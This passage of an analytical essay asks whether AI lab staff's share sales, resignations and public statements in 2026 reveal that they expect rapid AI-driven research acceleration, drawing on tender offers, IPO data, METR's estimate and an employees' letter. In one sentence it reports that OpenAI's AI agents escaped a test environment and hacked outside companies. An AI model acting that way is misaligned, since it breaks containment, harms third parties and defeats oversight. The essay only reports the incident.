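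In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Each share was then worth about 2.4 times the price that staff had turned down about two months earlier, so the employees who held on were right about the price. The 2.4 figure compares Anthropic's value before May's investment, $900 billion, with its value including the money raised in February, $380 billion. Dividing $965 billion by the $350 billion valuation offered to staff gives 2.8, which overstates the gain because the $965 billion includes the new money and the $350 billion leaves out February's.

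Employees didn't need to expect takeoff to be right to keep their shares. Drecksler reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion in March to more than $30 billion in April, while the sale price stayed at February's level. The price of the shares therefore fell from 20 times annualised revenue to less than 13 times. If investors had kept paying 20 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth at least $600 billion. An employee who followed the sales figures had a good reason to wait, even if they knew nothing about the next model. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026, which includes the period of the sale, was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

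Staff had also seen colleagues miss out on gains by selling early. Anthropic first bought back shares in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion (Wilson 2026, in *AI liquidity*). Anyone who sold then missed a roughly sixfold rise in less than a year. Bergman and Jenter concluded from their study of stock options that employees tend to expect past gains to continue.

A stock market listing was also coming, and The Information suggested that some staff expected to do better by selling after it, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). For these people, keeping their shares in April meant delaying a sale by some months, a much smaller bet than keeping them until takeoff.

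The shortfall was also small compared with what staff owned. When Anthropic listed in November, its roughly 5,300 employees had shares and options worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The company was worth about a third as much in April, so staff might have owned about $77 billion then. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic has since hired more people and granted more shares, and some of the shares hadn't vested. If it is about right, the full $6 billion would have been about 8% of what staff owned, so they would have kept more than nine-tenths of their stake whether they sold $4 billion or $6 billion.

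### Would someone who expects takeoff keep their shares?

Even if growth and the listing hadn't been enough to explain the choice, expecting takeoff isn't clearly a reason to keep shares. As with the shares Coxon gave up, that depends on whether employees expect shareholders to benefit from it.

Suppose an employee has a share worth $1 and expects it to be worth $1.50 in three years if there is no takeoff. She thinks there is a 30% chance of takeoff within that time, which would make the share worth $10 if shareholders are paid and nothing if they aren't. If she thinks shareholders have a 40% chance of being paid in a takeoff, the share is worth $4 on average in a takeoff and $2.25 overall. At 10%, it is worth $1 in a takeoff and $1.35 overall. A colleague who thinks takeoff is impossible values the same share at $1.50. Expecting takeoff therefore gives her more reason than her colleague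 to keep the share in the first case, and less in the second. With these invented numbers, they value the share equally if she thinks shareholders have a 15% chance of being paid in a takeoff.

There are several ways in which shareholders could end up with nothing, or much less than they hoped for:

- A rival could get there first and take most of the market.
- A government could take over the lab, or tax away most of its profits.
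- The lab might not put shareholders first. Anthropic must by law balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a nonprofit controls OpenAI.
- AI could kill everyone.

Expecting a catastrophe is a weaker reason to sell shares than it seems, because a catastrophe would make savings worthless too. An employee who thinks everyone may die within three years gains from selling only if she spends the money before then, on herself or on something she cares about, such as research to make catastrophe less likely. She may find it hard to spend $30 million on herself in that time, so fear of catastrophe explains a first sale better than it explains later ones.

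The same is true of somebody who expects AI to make nearly everything cheap. Extra money would be of little use after that, which is a reason, up to a point, to sell shares now and enjoy the money.

Employees might also keep shares as insurance against takeoff. A researcher would lose her salary if AI took over her job, but her employer's shares might rise sharply for the same reason. She might therefore keep them even if she thought takeoff unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

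Of two researchers with the same takeoff forecast, one could keep their shares while the other sells, depending on how they expect shareholders to fare and what they would do with the cash.

### Tax, risk and charity

Wilson notes that staff at private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any. If $10 million of shares vest and the tax rate is 40%, an employee needs $4 million in cash. She may have to sell $4 million of them at the next opportunity, even if she is sure the price will triple.

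Many people also sell to spread their risk. The $232 billion at Anthropic averages about $44 million per employee, and someone who sells half still has a lot to gain if the price rises. According to Tech Brew, many employees in the dot-com boom had to wait to sell even after their companies went public, and lost most of their paper fortunes when the bubble burst.

Charitable giving is as hard to interpret as selling. The tax deduction usually depends on what the shares are worth on the day of the gift, so a donor who expects the price to triple has a reason to wait. But a donor who thinks takeoff is near may want charities to have the money while it can still make a difference. The OpenAI staff who gave to donor-advised funds after selling the maximum $30 million of shares may not have expected a large price rise, may have thought takeoff was near, or may just have wanted a deduction that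 year.

### OpenAI buys the shares itself

In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, instead of inviting outside investors to buy them as it had before. 金融界 attributes the figure to a person familiar with the deal, and CNBC confirmed it, according to Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026). The purchase valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the same as in March, when it raised $122 billion.

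It is much more likely that Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff faced different choices than that they held different views about takeoff. If keeping shares showed that staff expected takeoff and selling this many showed that they didn't, Anthropic's staff would have expected it in April, and OpenAI's would have doubted it in August, about two weeks before the company began training a much stronger model. OpenAI was offering a five-month-old price, but its revenue hadn't jumped as Anthropic's had. Its listing could also slip to 2027, Сарычева reports in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, so staff who turned down the offer might have waited a long time for another chance to sell. Javier Avalos, who runs the data company Caplight, told The Information that many of OpenAI's staff had been fully vested for some time, which puts a company under pressure to let them sell.

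OpenAI's decision to buy is also hard to interpret. Its managers probably know more about its future models than most of the staff who sold. If they had been sure that takeoff would soon multiply the company's value, shares at an $852 billion valuation would have been a bargain. But they would also have had a strong reason to spend the $7 billion on computing power, since that might decide who reached takeoff first. The $7 billion was about 6% of what OpenAI had raised in March, so it could probably afford to buy both the shares and the computing power.

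### After Anthropic's listing

Staff who had waited for Anthropic's listing got their chance to sell on 19 November. The company sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Five days later they had fallen to $81.91. At that price the company was still worth about $1.1 trillion, so people who had turned down the spring offer held shares worth far more than they would have received for them then.

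Waiting for a listing doesn't always pay off. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), and the rest become available in stages.

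Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing. They sold at $83, a price fixed before trading began, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), so they weren't reacting to the later fall in the share price. This timing doesn't support Tangermann's suggestion in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) that they had seen "the writing on the wall", though he admitted that nobody can determine their motives.

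Each of the seven founders sold exactly 3,378,378 shares, which also suggests a plan. On 10 November, Anthropic had told investors to expect a price between $70 and $78. At the midpoint of $74, each founder's shares would have been worth almost exactly $250 million, so the founders probably agreed on that round sum in advance. Lakonishok and Lee found that even heavy selling by managers didn't predict poor returns, and seven identical sales at a listing are more routine than most insider sales.

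Outsiders may learn less about ordinary employees now that Anthropic is public. Journalists can find out the total that staff sold in a tender offer, but most employees don't have to report their trades on the stock market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers other than the founders, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, when 857 million changed hands. They could have made anywhere from none to more than a third of that day's sales. Holders can sell up to another 303 million shares from 15 December, but some of these belong to Anthropic's business partners, so a fall in the price then won't show that staff have lost faith in the company, let alone in takeoff.

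## Evidence that could separate expected takeoff from ordinary competition

Either expected takeoff or ordinary competition could explain most of the moves, offers and share sales between 2024 and 2026, partly because outsiders see them one at a time. Outsiders rarely know what someone who resigned had seen inside the lab, or what similar colleagues did in the same month. They would learn more from comparisons, especially between people who know different things about unreleased models but face the same job market.

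### Where the two readings disagree

| Observation | Expectation reading | Competition reading | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of moves | Moves cluster after staff first see a jump in capability and before the public hears of it | Moves cluster after the release, or around vesting dates, bonuses and rivals' offers | Dates of resignations and of first internal tests |
| Access to unreleased models | Staff with access change their behaviour before similar colleagues do | Both groups change together, or rivals' offers explain the difference | Access records matched to staff records |
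| Pay and computing budgets | Researchers' pay grows faster than computing budgets, even without a new bidder | Pay grows with computing budgets, or jumps when a new bidder arrives | Researchers' pay and research computing costs at each lab |
| Contract length | All labs shorten contracts at once, including those that lose few staff | Labs shorten them one by one, starting with those losing people | Dated contract terms from every lab |
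| Junior hiring | Labs hire fewer junior researchers while senior pay rises | Growing labs hire and raise pay at every level | Hires and pay by seniority |
| Share decisions with no listing near | Staff with access keep or sell unusual amounts compared with colleagues | Decisions follow revenue, tax bills and the wait since the last sale | What each person could sell and did sell |

The best test is to compare staff at the same lab who have and haven't used an unreleased model, before the model is announced. Both groups have the same chief executive, own shares in the same company and hear from the same recruiters, so most ordinary motives affect them all. If only those who have used the model start behaving differently, the job market is an unlikely explanation.

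The pay test is harder to interpret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking computing's share of a lab's research spending, which labs could calculate from their existing accounts. A lab that spends $9 billion on research computing and $3 billion on staff and everything else has a share of 75%. If it raises computing spending by 20% and, to win over the last human researchers who matter, raises other spending by 50%, the share falls to about 71%. But the share should rise as AI takes over work from people. Expecting takeoff could therefore lower the share while automation raises it, and a lab in the middle of a takeoff might show no change.

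Anthropic's company-wide totals, like Meta's, would hide the pay that matters here, because even enormous raises for a few dozen researchers would be hard to detect next to the company's computing commitments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, or about $169 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees.

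Labs may hire fewer junior engineers because their current AI tools already do some of the work, whatever they expect next year. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A fall in junior hiring would be clearer evidence that labs expect takeoff if it came in jobs that AI can't yet do but that take people years to learn.

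AI labs did not all shorten the wait for new staff's first shares at the same time. Anthropic still required six months after OpenAI had abolished its wait. This is slight evidence for ordinary competition rather than expected takeoff.

Share sales held well before a listing are also hard to find. After submitting a confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic announced that this gave it "the option to go public", so its staff made every later decision with a listing in mind. A younger lab might be a better place to look, but fewer of its staff would have vested shares.

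### An event study by access

An event study compares what happened around a dated event with what would normally have happened. In one such study, Li and colleagues matched companies that had moved sharply up the study's hiring ranking with others whose value had been following a similar path. The companies that had moved up went on to gain value. A similar study could compare employees.

It would need two dates for each major model: the day the lab first let some staff use it or see its results, and the day the public learned of it. Only insiders know about the model between those dates. The researcher would compare that period with the year before, for four groups:

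- lab staff with access to the model;
- colleagues at the same lab without access, matched by job, seniority and the amount of vested stock they hold;
- staff at technology companies that don't train frontier models, in jobs like those of the first group;
- staff at those same companies in jobs like those of the second group.

The outside groups are needed because people with access tend to be more senior, and recruiters may be pursuing senior people everywhere. The table uses invented numbers to show the calculation for departures per 100 staff per quarter.

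| Group | Year before | Between first access and announcement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, with access | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Lab, without access | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Other companies, jobs like those with access | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Other companies, jobs like those without access | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Quarterly departures per 100 staff rose by 2.0 more among lab staff with access than among their colleagues. The equivalent difference at the other companies was 0.5, and the lab would probably have had the same difference without access. The remaining 1.5 might be due to access.

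The researcher would do the same for share sales, measured as the fraction of eligible shares each person sold. Arrivals need a different approach, because nobody has access before joining. The researcher could count how many new recruits used to work with somebody who now has access, and how many used to work with somebody who doesn't. People who have seen a startling model may urge their former colleagues to join, or to stay away.

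Someone who expects takeoff might leave or stay, and might keep shares or sell them, so the study should test for a difference in either direction. It should also include some models that turned out to be only slightly better than their predecessors. Access to those models shouldn't change anyone's plans, so if the same difference appeared, it would have to be due to something else about the people with access.

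Expected takeoff would be best supported if staff with early access to a model began to differ from colleagues without it soon after they got access, in both departures and share sales, and if the difference narrowed after the announcement as everyone else learned the same thing. Ordinary competition would be better supported if the two groups behaved alike until the release, or if differences between them followed rivals' offers and bonus dates.

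Departures alone wouldn't distinguish expected takeoff from ordinary competition. Rivals have good reason to recruit people who know how a new model works, so staff with access may leave more often because they get more offers. But an offer gives them little reason to change what they do with vested shares, which they can generally keep after leaving. A difference in share sales between staff with and without access would therefore be harder to explain by recruitment.

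Anthropic's share sale in spring 2026 would have been a good test. It opened in February and closed by 10 April. On 7 April, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws. Some employees had presumably used Mythos while deciding whether to sell. Anthropic's very fast revenue growth could explain why staff kept so many shares, but people without access to Mythos could know about that too. If employees with access kept a larger fraction of their shares than similar colleagues without it, revenue wouldn't explain the difference. Anthropic may still have the records needed to check this.

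### Small numbers, secrecy and common causes

Even with a perfect design, a modest effect at one lab would be hard to detect. If 500 people had access to a new model, 500 similar colleagues didn't, and about 3% of each group normally left in a quarter, each group would have about 15 departures. Chance would produce a gap of 11 or more about one time in twenty, so departures among people with access would have to rise by about 70% to be distinguishable from chance. Combining ten such releases would lower the necessary rise to about 22%, but the same people would appear in the data repeatedly.

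Outsiders also can't get the access records. They can count departures from public career profiles, which people often update late, but a profile doesn't show which models someone could use. Employees who supplied that information would be taking a risk. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. More realistically, a lab could let an independent evaluator do the calculation inside the company and publish only the differences between groups.

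Several events can also fall in the same few months. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos, finished a share sale, prepared for a listing and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A researcher who found unusual departures that summer would struggle to link them to any one event. Comparing people with and without access would still remove any effect that was the same for both groups.

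### Why ten exits can count as one

Counting each departure as separate evidence is misleading when the same event causes many of them. Suppose ten researchers leave a lab in the month after its chief executive merges two teams. An observer thinks each exit is twice as likely if insiders expect takeoff as if they don't, and treats the ten exits as independent. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1,024, which raises a 20% probability that insiders expect takeoff to 99.6%.

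But if the merger caused all ten exits, the probability of seeing them is

P(merger) × P(ten exits, given the merger)

If people who dislike the merger leave regardless of what they think about AI, the second factor is the same whether or not insiders expect takeoff, so it cancels out of the ratio and only the merger counts as evidence. If the chief executive is 1.2 times as likely to merge the teams when insiders expect takeoff, the ten exits together have a ratio of 1.2. They raise the 20% to about 23%, and an eleventh exit for the same reason would not raise it further.

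In practice, some of the ten would have had their own reasons for leaving. As a rough formula, n related observations are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. Ten exits count as about 1.1 independent ones if the correlation is 0.9, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 5.3 if it is 0.1. The correlation was probably high for xAI's founders, who left while Musk was reorganising the company, and for the OpenAI safety staff who left around the time their team broke up.

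### METR's measurement of acceleration

Outsiders no longer have to rely on insiders' behaviour, because there is now some direct evidence about both takeoff and what insiders expect. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most useful because it measures progress itself, so observers don't have to infer what insiders believe and then ask whether they are right.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

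The result depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores, and reasonable alternatives give from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". A lab could double its pace in this way without a takeoff following.

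The public also has to trust METR more than it would like, because METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

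Anthropic didn't pay METR, but METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Competition for staff affects evaluators too. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Anthropic's stated expectation

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to showing outsiders what a lab expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

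To meet this threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Expecting that further acceleration is close to expecting that takeoff is beginning, although progress could speed up further without becoming explosive. Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

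Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate and to hold back in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered shares from existing holders as well as from the company. Investors may pay more for a lab whose research is speeding itself up. But a company selling shares risks lawsuits if it conceals bad news, and it doesn't want to frighten customers or regulators. Mowshowitz thinks the October version played down the danger "quite a lot".

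Anthropic has already played down its rate of acceleration at least once. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version added that the overall factor plausibly did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was accurate as a best guess but left out how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

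### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July letter, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. The first 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total passed 1,200 within a day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

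A signature on the letter can't separate people who have strong expectations of takeoff from people who have weak ones. The letter says only that companies "could be close" and that the world "may need" to buy time, so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of takeoff could reasonably sign. Employees also risked little by signing, since several bosses signed too and OpenAI published its own endorsement of the idea, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

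The signatures aren't independent either, because colleagues can persuade each other and signatories may have been reacting to OpenAI's hacking incident, which had become public only a week before. Even if all 1,324 signatories worked in research or advanced engineering at the ten companies Zeki tracks, they would be about 6% of those employees. The others may have disagreed, disliked petitions or never seen the letter.

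The comments are more informative because signatories state their beliefs in them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, thinks the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Marcus and Kokotajlo interpreted John Schulman's departure from OpenAI in opposite ways. Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote about the possible need for coordination "as automated AI research accelerates progress". However, only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories had comments on the site, and people with strong views are more likely to write one.

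### Asking insiders directly

Interviews avoid some of this selection, since the researcher chooses whom to ask. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier labs were less sceptical about explosive growth than academics were. That could be because lab staff see more, or because people who already believe in explosive growth prefer to work at labs. Interviewing the same people before and after they get access to unreleased models would help distinguish these explanations.

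Asking staff directly doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic staff's informal reports of a speed-up of about 12 times have similar problems, although Cotra reached a similar figure by a separate method.

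Labs may tailor their public statements, as well as their pay, to keep staff. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best researchers. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. A chief executive who signs a letter about the dangers of automated research may be sincere and also need to attract researchers. OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its technology.

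Insiders' warnings were still worth listening to in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that people at the labs had been saying for some time that the private evidence pointed to short timelines. But METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders who discounted the warnings because insiders had an interest in making them would have been further from METR's eventual estimate.

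### What conduct can still add

Direct evidence has changed opinions but has not settled the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many forecasters reconsidering their timelines after METR's report. Yet Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the researcher Ege Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Even if each departure had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on takeoff itself, it would take about eight independent departures to move Erdil's odds from 1 to 4 to even. One more resignation should therefore hardly change the estimate of someone who has read METR's report.

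Conduct can still help show whether people mean what they say. Anthropic's safety policy describes the company's plans for the threshold, including recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. According to Zinner, the company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Because these plans take money and researchers' time, carrying them out promptly would support Anthropic's stated expectation, particularly where the measures slow its own work. A long delay would be a reason to doubt that expectation, or at least to doubt that the company takes the consequences seriously.

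Staff behavior can't reveal a small misstatement. In August, Anthropic's staff could have known that the true speed-up might be slightly above 2 when the public version put it below 2, but few people would change jobs over that difference. It would be easier to catch a lab that privately expected its models to automate research within months while publicly predicting years, because staff with access to the private forecast might start making quite different decisions from their colleagues.

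Outsiders could run one such check without the labs' help, because many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names and job titles. A researcher could match them with similar colleagues who didn't sign and follow both groups through public career profiles for a year or two. If signatories more often left the industry, moved into safety work or joined labs they considered more careful, that would suggest their signatures reflected a belief strong enough to act on. Signing would look more like an easy way to express general concern if both groups made these moves at the same rate.
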